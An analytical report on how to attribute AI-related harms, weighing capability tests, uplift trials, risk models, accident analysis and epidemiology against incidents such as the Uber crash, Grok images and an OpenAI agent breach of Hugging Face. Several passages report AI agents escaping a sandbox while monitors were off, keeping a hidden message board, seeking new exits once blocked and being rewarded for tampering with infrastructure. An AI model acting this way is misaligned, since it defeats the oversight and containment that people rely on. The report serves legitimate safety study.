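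Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but the difference could matter in practice because Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold.

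Competition between companies, an enabling condition in many threat models, appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) mainly as a reason for promising less. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 version replaced this approach, and Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does promise to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The argument for not pausing alone is reasonable, but even the least careful company in a race could make it.

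### What a capability test can see

A simple formula separates what a test measures from what it leaves out:

yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, criminals attack hospitals' computer systems 1,000 times a year, 1 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. A new AI model then doubles the chance of success, attracts five times as many attackers, or does both.

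| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $10 million |
| Chance doubles | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $20 million |
| Attempts rise fivefold | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | $50 million |
| Both | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | $100 million |

A good capability test could detect the doubled chance. If a company then assumed that nothing else would change, it would forecast 20 successful attacks, but the true number would be 100. The test would find nothing in the third situation, where the damage is more than twice that in the second.

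When both changes happen, restoring the old chance of success would prevent 50 of the 100 attacks, and restoring the old number of attempts would prevent 80, so the attributable fractions are 50 and 80 percent. Forty of the attacks needed both changes. A company's work to make its model less useful to attackers is therefore worthwhile even if the number of attempts matters more. Hospitals could also halve the damage by keeping better backups, with no change to the model.

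However, the number of attempts depends partly on capability. According to Jackson and colleagues, in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in one month. The agent's speed and autonomy, which a test could measure, let one person make many attempts. Attempts can also increase for reasons that have little to do with what a model can do. Grok could already undress women in photos months before the surge of January 2026, which happened mostly because more people knew about it.

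The simple multiplication can also overstate the risk. The new attackers a model attracts may be less competent than the existing ones, so the average chance of success could fall as attempts rise. Defenders also get better tools.

### Trials of how much a model helps novices

Researchers can measure the chance of success more realistically by having people use the model. In an *uplift trial*, they randomly assign participants to work with the model or without it (usually with ordinary internet access) and compare how well the two groups do. Randomisation removes the kind of confounding that makes the link between chatbots and suicide hard to study.

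OpenAI reported an early trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

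A year later, in 2025, Anthropic got quite different results when it tested Claude Opus 4 by asking people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the danger.

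*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, rather than just plan it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had just the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

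This is limited evidence that the need for practical skill still protected the world in mid-2025, because the range includes everything from a slight hindrance to considerably more than a doubling. It is weak evidence about later models. The sample was large for a study of this kind, but detecting a change in rare successes requires a far larger one. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent, as in the hospital example. Researchers therefore choose easier tasks, such as writing plans, and have to guess how far the results carry over.

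Even a perfect uplift trial fixes most of the conditions around an attempt. The researchers recruit the participants, supply the equipment and decide how long everyone works, and no police officer or suspicious supplier interrupts the work. In the formula, the trial estimates how much a model raises the chance of success for someone who is already trying, but not how many people would try or whether the model increases that number.

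### Quantitative models of cyber risk

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so there is at least some evidence about the other factors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI built nine models of different kinds of attack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The first two quantities together give the number of attempts in the formula above.

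The estimates came from human experts, who could revise their answers after seeing one another's, and from language models playing the part of experts. Both judged what a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark would mean for each quantity. A computer then drew thousands of values from the ranges they gave and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible harm. In the risk models, AI makes attacks faster and more effective and extends them to more targets, and the balance of these effects varies with the kind of attack.

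This work supplies much of what a capability test leaves out, but most of the numbers it adds are opinions. An expert who has never seen a model with a given score has to imagine how criminals would use one. Language models that imitate experts may repeat what experts have already written. The results are probably more useful for identifying which quantity matters most than for forecasting losses.

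Jackson and colleagues propose a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors pointing to it. Their case study covers how AI affects the realism, targeting and volume of phishing messages, as well as AI tools that defend against them.

A small invented network shows what this adds. A phishing message is either convincing or crude, and it meets either a weak or a strong filter. Its chance of success is:

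| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing message | 10% | 2% |
| Crude message | 2% | 1% |

Without AI, 20 percent of messages are convincing, so the overall chance of success against a weak filter is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. With AI, 80 percent are convincing, and the chance rises to 8.4 percent. Against a strong filter, it rises only from 1.2 to 1.8 percent. The same improvement in the model adds 4.8 percentage points against a weak filter and 0.6 against a strong one, an eightfold difference that a test of writing quality would not detect. A regulator could use such a network to compare restricting the model with improving filters. If new evidence showed that most companies had weak filters, the regulator could update the estimate without testing the model again.

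### The Code of Practice's list of risk sources

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official list of what to examine. It divides the sources of systemic risk into a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to deceive), and its "affordances" together with other sources, including the context of release. An affordance is something a model is in a position to do because of what it is connected to. The third part of the list includes:

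- access to tools, computing power and physical systems
- how the developer releases and distributes the model
- the level of human oversight
- the security of the infrastructure, and how easily someone could remove the safeguards
- the number of users
- the balance between attackers and defenders, including how many people might misuse the model and how motivated they are
- interactions with other AI systems

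The list covers most of the technical conditions behind the Hugging Face breach. It also covers both parts of the hospital example, since it includes the number and motivation of attackers as well as capabilities.

But the Code treats these sources differently when a developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A company can therefore examine its users and defences in detail and still set tiers that depend only on the model. The drafters had a practical reason for this, since tiers must be measurable and there is no agreed measure of attackers' motivation.

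Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established risk management starts by defining the system's operating conditions and boundaries, the relevant features of the organisation and the external context of use. They found that the safety practices emerging for advanced AI are often out of line with these established methods, partly because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The developer of a chatbot with a billion users can't describe a typical user or use in the way that the maker of an insulin pump can describe the typical patient.

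### The case for testing capability first

A developer can test a model before release, while it can still hold the model back, but it cannot yet observe how millions of people will use the model. An evaluation that waited for good evidence about users would document incidents that had already happened, too late to inform the decision to release.

Capability is also often a necessary condition for harm. If a model gives a would-be attacker no useful help, the number of people with access to it doesn't matter. Evaluators can then rule out a whole threat model with one result, which takes far less work than studying every possible attacker and target.

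The strongest argument concerns models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, filter requests and withdraw access. After it publishes the weights, other people can remove the filters and connect the model to any tools they like, and the company can't take it back. A test under today's conditions could soon be out of date, but every copy keeps the model's underlying abilities. This is a good reason to test such a model under the most dangerous realistic conditions, including with tools and extra training, though someone still has to decide which conditions those are.

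For other harms, incident evidence supports looking beyond capability tests. The Dutch benefits model and Uber's driving software would have fallen far below any company's threshold for catastrophic capability, and CSET's researcher found many harms from simple systems. A capability test would not have helped much with Grok either, because everybody already knew that software could undress people in photos, and a test is informative only when its result is in doubt. When a capability is already common and easy to obtain, asking about access and safeguards is much more useful.

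The two bodies of evidence concern different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. Company frameworks are meant for catastrophes, which are absent from the incident databases, and a weak model probably can't help a novice cause a pandemic. Simple systems have done most of the recorded damage, but relaxing the frameworks' capability tests for that reason would be a mistake. Still, passing those tests shows very little about ordinary harm.

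A model's surroundings also matter more as models improve. While a model is incapable of something dangerous, its developer can cite that alone as the reason it is safe. Once the developer can no longer rule the capability out, the argument has to rest on safeguards, monitoring and restricted access. OpenAI's later experiment suggests that the setup customers get can cut dangerous behaviour more than a hundredfold. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a system for an attack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

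Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on sandboxing, code review and the monitoring of models during training and evaluations. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, citing recent incidents with its models. The change is small, but it shows that incidents, as well as capability tests, can alter a company's risk assessment.

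### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using capability to control the pace of the whole industry. Writing as the company's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) said that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Its *loss* is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, about 2.1 in this example. Lower perplexity and loss mean that the model predicts text better.

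Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their two principles are that limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

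Perplexity measures nothing about users, tools or defences, so it covers even less of a model's surroundings than a dangerous-capability test does. It also doesn't distinguish skill in chemistry from skill in poetry. But it is a number that a company can calculate, which makes a shared limit easier to write down. A shared limit would also let a careful company slow down without falling behind its competitors.

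In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could easily game it, and a limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning. That shift could itself be harmful, because OpenAI's agents had received high rewards for tampering with infrastructure in this kind of training.

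Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress perplexity fails to capture. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably also shift money and staff to kinds of training the cap didn't cover.

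In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say such a limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing AI development. They point out that a company could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look much weaker than it was. They would still include perplexity among several measures.

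The condition for lifting a limit may matter more than the measure. Pachocki's condition is that developers become able to monitor their models, which depends on a model's surroundings as well as the model itself. But the ability to monitor is not enough, since OpenAI had monitors but was not running them when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers would also need to show that they had switched the monitors on and that someone had the authority to act on an alert.

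## How accident analysis and epidemiology compare as methods of attribution

Investigators can use accident analysis to establish that OpenAI's monitors were off when its agents broke into Hugging Face. To learn how much the missing monitors raised the chance of a breach, they need to use epidemiological methods and compare runs with and without monitoring. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

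| | Accident analysis | Epidemiology |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How did this event come about? | How much more often does the harm occur with a factor than without it? |
| Data | Logs, documents and interviews about one event | Counts of people or events with and without the harm, and with and without the factor |
| Output | A diagram or list of contributing causes | A relative risk or an attributable fraction |
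| Interacting causes | Joins them with arrows or gates that carry no weights | Counts one case towards every factor it needed, so shares can exceed 100 percent |
| Usual failure | Analysts disagree, or find what their method prompts them to find | Confounding, or a factor that hardly varies |

Here is what each contributed to the five incidents:

| Incident | Accident analysis | Epidemiology or simple counting | More informative |
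|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Uber had removed two defences and rarely watched the video of its operators | Almost nothing, since there was one death | Accident analysis |
| Chatbots and suicide | A transcript records what a chatbot wrote to one person | About 108,000 weekly ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect | Epidemiology for the number of deaths, transcripts for a single death |
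| Hugging Face breach | Staff saw two warnings, and the tests restarted without monitoring | The setup customers get could cut the dangerous tendency more than a hundredfold | Accident analysis |
| Dutch benefits scandal | An inquiry traced how the all-or-nothing repayment rule took hold | The model had selected only 11 to 15 percent of recognised victims | Counting, on the model's share of the harm |
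| Grok's images | Users could already undress women with Grok seven months earlier | Grok's output rose about 14-fold after Musk's posts | Counting |

Accident analysis worked better for single, well-documented events, and epidemiology worked better for many similar cases. Each also filled gaps in the other. The 2020 Dutch inquiry could not examine risk profiles that used nationality, so a count of victims was needed to show how few of them the model had selected. Accident analysis revealed that an OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board in May, which no count would have shown.

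Investigators can also rerun AI incidents, which is not usually possible in accident analysis or epidemiology. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations, and OpenAI reran ExploitGym with a different setup. A rerun comes close to a direct but-for test. But a company can rerun a model much more easily than a decision by its on-call staff. Reruns will therefore produce good evidence about technical conditions and hardly any about organisational ones, and readers could wrongly conclude that the technical conditions matter more.

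### Whether analysts agree

If two competent analysts study the same accident and report different causes, neither report is a safe basis for policy. Researchers have tested agreement between analysts most thoroughly for HFACS, which sorts causes into four levels, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013), 125 people classified 95 causes from real accident reports just after a two-day course. Their agreement averaged 84.8 percent on the level and 68.7 percent on the finer category.

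Enabling conditions were not always harder to classify than errors. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.82 for unsafe acts, 0.80 for organisational influences and 0.73 for unsafe supervision. Of the five least reliable categories, three concerned supervision and two were kinds of error.

Those results are good, but the task was an easy version because Ergai gave the participants a short statement of each cause. Shappell and Wiegmann, who had developed HFACS, also co-authored the journal version, published under the same title (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a review of 14 papers, also found that most of them reported acceptable agreement and that training improved it. Agreement can be much worse without a course. *Coding ATC incident data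 using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) found low consensus in a group of only seven air traffic controllers and human factors specialists. Ergai puts their agreement on categories at about 35 percent and notes that they had trained themselves from a workbook.

Finding the causes of an accident is harder than labelling them. O'Connor (2008) tested the U.S. Department of Defense version of HFACS by having 123 naval aviators read an account of one of two real accidents and identify its causes using 147 detailed codes. At least half of the readers chose the same 7 codes for one accident and the same 10 for the other, but agreement on those 17 codes never reached the level that O'Connor counted as substantial. The aviators agreed much more about which codes to reject, but most of the 147 codes were irrelevant to both accidents.

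AcciMap has been tested on the Tempe crash itself. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed the crash twice, four weeks apart. They received a list of 37 contributing factors, so they only had to place each factor on a level and draw the arrows. The researchers compared ten of the more experienced analysts with one another. One measure was the hit rate, the share of one analyst's choices that another had also made, and they counted anything above 0.80 as acceptable.

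| Task | Typical hit rate between analysts |
|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing factors on levels | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: drawing arrows between factors | 0.27 |
| AcciMap overall | 0.42 |
| STAMP-CAST overall | 0.57 |

The arrows in an AcciMap are its causal claims, and on average only 36 percent of the arrows an analyst drew the second time matched the first attempt. When Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, they warned that its lack of a built-in classification scheme could make it less reliable. STAMP-CAST also did better on the study's overall measure, a correlation that accounts for both the options analysts chose and those they rejected (0.49, against 0.31 for AcciMap). On this evidence, STAMP-CAST would have been the safer choice for an analyst working alone.

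Most of the participants were new to these methods and had an hour for each analysis. A professional team with months to work would probably agree more often, but it would also have to find the 37 factors. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes an earlier study in which three teams drew AcciMaps of the same healthcare case. They identified factors close to the physical work more consistently than organisational ones, and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. Together with Ergai's results, this suggests that analysts can label an organisational condition fairly reliably once somebody has written it down, but often disagree about whether it was present and what it led to.

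### Finding what the method looks for

In 2009 the researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined accident investigation manuals. Each manual was based on some model of how accidents happen, and the causes found in an investigation reflected that model. The researchers called this "what you look for is what you find". The causes found then typically became the problems to fix, so the remedies could miss whatever the manual left out. The comparison of eight methods on the Tempe crash fits this well, since the methods differed mainly in how far up the system they prompted the analyst to look.

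The principle also applies to methods that direct analysts to look for enabling conditions. An AcciMap has a level for government, so an analyst who fills it in will probably find something the government did wrong. Finding such an error this way is not independent evidence that the government contributed to the accident.

Investigators who work without a method can be biased too. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports four experiments in which people judged someone who ordered a harmful act and someone else who carried it out. Participants rated the person who carried it out as more of a cause, although the victim would have survived if either had refused. An investigator with no prompts is likely to share this tendency, and a checklist with questions about management at least works against it.

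### Where to stop, and what hindsight adds

Every condition has earlier conditions. A popular technique called the "five whys" deals with this by asking "why?" five times. For Tempe, the answers might go as follows. The car hit Herzberg because the operator was looking down. She could do so unnoticed because she was alone. She was alone because Uber had merged two jobs. Uber merged them to run more cars, and it wanted more cars so that it could develop its system faster. A sixth question would lead to Uber's investors or competitors. But if the first answer is that the car failed to brake, the questions lead to the one-second delay and the false alarms behind it, and may never reach the operator. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, notes that the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote the technique, although there is no evidence that it is effective.

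The facts of an accident don't determine how far back investigators should trace its causes. They can sensibly stop at a condition that the accident report's readers can change, but then the "root" cause depends on who the readers are. Uber's managers could stop at the staffing rule, while a federal agency would continue to Arizona's oversight. Epidemiologists avoid having to decide how far back to go by estimating the effect of one named factor at a time, though someone still has to choose the factor.

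Hindsight creates a different problem. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose the staff of an AI company notice 400 odd things that agents do in a year, and one of them precedes a breach. An investigator who works backwards from the breach finds a clear warning that the staff ignored. The staff saw 400 signs that looked much alike, and stopping a run for each of them might have been impractical. To judge them fairly, the investigator needs to know how many similar signs led nowhere, which is a question about rates. (This excuses OpenAI only partly, because its responders had correctly identified the message board in June.)

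Hospitals have the longest record of investigating their own failures in this way, and that record is discouraging. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double-check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster and a new protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had picked it.

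Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root cause analysis in health care, beginning with the name, which suggests a single root cause. Hospitals usually leave the analysis to local teams with limited expertise, who must finish within 60 days in Britain or 45 in the United States. The teams may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience" that leaves out whatever the organisation would rather not change. Some causes lie with equipment suppliers, whom a hospital can't control. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45 to 70 percent.

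These criticisms are mostly about how hospitals use the method, and Peerally and colleagues still call it promising. An independent agency such as the NTSB avoids several of the problems, but an AI company that investigates itself has the same ones as hospitals, because it too depends on its own staff and has a reputation to protect.

An analysis can pass the omission test and still fail to prevent anything. The wrong-lens investigation identified an enabling condition, the second lens in the room, but failed at the next step because its remedies were mostly instructions to be more careful. This is common. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites a study in which training and policy reinforcement were the usual results of such analyses.

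*The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health services, cites work which found that investigators rarely identify a root cause and that root cause analysis is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide. This is a good reason to doubt any investigation that attributes a chatbot user's suicide to a single root cause, whether the chatbot or a long history of depression.

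Peerally and colleagues recommend using professional investigators and analyzing many incidents together. Combining incidents would bring accident analysis closer to epidemiology, but a larger collection of failures would still need to be compared with operations that went well.

### Krieger's objection to "proximal" and "distal"

Epidemiologists often call causes close to a disease "proximal" and those further back "distal". Frakt's *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm* gives income as an example of a distal factor, because people think of it as affecting health through things like where someone works and lives. In 2008 the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued that her field should drop both words because they conflate distance in space, distance in time, level (from cells up to societies) and causal strength.

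Krieger used tobacco as an example. The tobacco industry operates at a higher level than the chemistry of smoke, but it isn't further from the smoker in any useful sense, because the brand, the price and the smoke all reach the smoker through the same cigarette. Calling the industry "distal" makes its influence sound weak and its responsibility remote. Krieger proposed that researchers instead state the level they mean, the pathway by which a cause acts, and who has the power to change it.

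Her objection also applies to AI incidents. Uber had switched off a braking system that was in the car, and OpenAI's monitors were off when the breach happened, so neither enabling condition was distant. The distinction between mechanisms and enabling conditions is still valid if it refers only to the role a factor plays. People misuse it when they take "proximate" to mean strong, or assume that a condition must lie far back in time.

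### A condition that hardly varies

Competition between AI companies is an enabling condition in many threat models, but it is very hard to study statistically because every leading company competes. The same problem arises in Geoffrey Rose's hypothetical population where everyone smokes. Researchers can instead study a related factor that varies, such as whether a company rushed a model release because a competitor was about to launch.

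Suppose that half of all releases are rushed, and that serious incidents follow 6 in every 100 rushed releases and 4 in every 100 others, for an average of 5. If no release were rushed, the rate would fall to 4, so rushing accounts for (5 − 4)/5 = 20 percent of incidents. But the unrushed releases also come from competing companies, which may have small safety teams because of the competition. If the rate without any competition would be 2, then competition accounts for (5 − 2)/5 = 60 percent of incidents. A study comparing rushed and unrushed releases would find the 20 percent and miss the other 40 percentage points, because nobody can observe releases made without competition.

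Researchers could also compare AI with less competitive industries or with its own earlier years, but these differ in too many other ways to give a precise estimate of the effect of competition. Because AI companies respond to one another, data on ten of them is closer to one independent observation than to ten.

Accident analysis can do somewhat better than epidemiology at showing that competition contributed to a particular incident. For example, minutes or e-mails might show that managers dropped a particular test because a competitor was ahead. This evidence would not show how many other incidents competition had contributed to.

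### The case for blocking the last step

One response to all these difficulties is to leave the background causes alone and block the harm itself. William Haddon, an American physician who led the federal government's first road safety agency, built a theory of prevention on this idea in the 1960s and 1970s. He treated injury as energy reaching the body in amounts it cannot withstand. A seat belt or a collapsible steering column reduces that energy whether the driver was drunk, tired or unlucky. Haddon argued that people should choose countermeasures by how much damage they prevent, and that the largest contributor to a crash is not necessarily the best thing to change.

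His approach largely avoids the stopping problem, and analysts don't have to agree about the arrows on a diagram to use it. The Volvo's own braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations, whether the operator's inattention came from her character, her shifts or the tendency of automation to make people complacent. The AI equivalents include sandboxes with no route to the internet, filters on images of real people, and backups in hospitals.

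The philosopher James Woodward gives a more general reason to prefer some causes to others. On his account, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Many conditions pass this test, but they are not equally useful. A *stable* causal relation still holds when circumstances change. A *specific* cause gives fine control over one effect and disturbs little else. For example, a radio's tuning dial gives finer control over which station plays than its power switch does. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* describes stability as one of several properties by which philosophers compare causes, in answer to the view that all causes are on a par.

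This case is especially strong for infectious disease. In discussing AIDS, *Mono-Causal and Multi-Causal Theories of Disease* argues for an account that includes many causes, some of them social, but still gives the microbe special importance. Poverty affects who becomes infected and who gets treatment, but how it does so varies between societies, whereas drugs that suppress the virus work in any society where patients can get them.

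By these criteria, Uber's one-second braking delay was an excellent target for intervention. Removing it would reliably make the car brake earlier in an emergency, whereas a campaign to improve safety culture might work at some companies and not others.

However, the criteria don't always favour the last step. The Dutch repayment rule was a standing condition, and it was about as specific and stable as a cause can be. Changing it made repayment demands proportionate to parents' errors, whichever check had found them. Blocking the agents' route out of OpenAI's sandbox worked for less than a day after the tests resumed. The agents still had an unsolved task and looked for another way out, whereas the energy in a car crash doesn't seek another route to the driver. Haddon's approach is therefore most convincing when the hazard doesn't adapt, or when the barrier covers every route it could take.

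### Hazards that people already knew about

A barrier also has to be in use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hazards behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. Engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather raised the risk of launching the space shuttle Challenger, but pressure at NASA and its contractor led them to launch anyway. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed it.

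Kroll and colleagues trace such failures to six recurring problems: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, hostility to bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and passing responsibility down to operators. They think AI companies repeat all six, for instance by treating a benchmark score as proof of safety.

They accept the use of barriers. They quote a 1915 text on machine guards which recommends that a machine should not proceed until the worker has done what safety requires, and they would rather remove a hazard by design than control it. Haddon would have agreed with both. They disagree with him about whether the search for causes can stop once someone has found a good barrier. If an organisation has a barrier and leaves it off, it may leave a better one off too.

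One of their examples, the "error budget", suggests what would help. At large technology companies, managers agree in advance on a limit for some services' failures. When a service exceeds its limit, the company can delay new launches until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The budget turns pressure to launch, a vague condition, into a rule with a definite effect, roughly in line with Woodward's criteria. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for confirming that a severe alert is false works in a similar way.

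*Unsafe at any AUC* draws its evidence from disasters, but many organisations work in a rush and hear warnings, and most of them don't have a disaster. Without counting those organisations, nobody can say how much a rushed culture adds to the risk. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The paper's summary of the Uber crash attributes it to the operator's role as a backup to automation without mentioning that she was streaming a television show, so people who look for organisational causes can overlook a proximate one. But investigators don't need a comparison group to establish that an organisation had a safeguard and wasn't using it, as with OpenAI's monitors and the cameras Uber had pointed at its operators.
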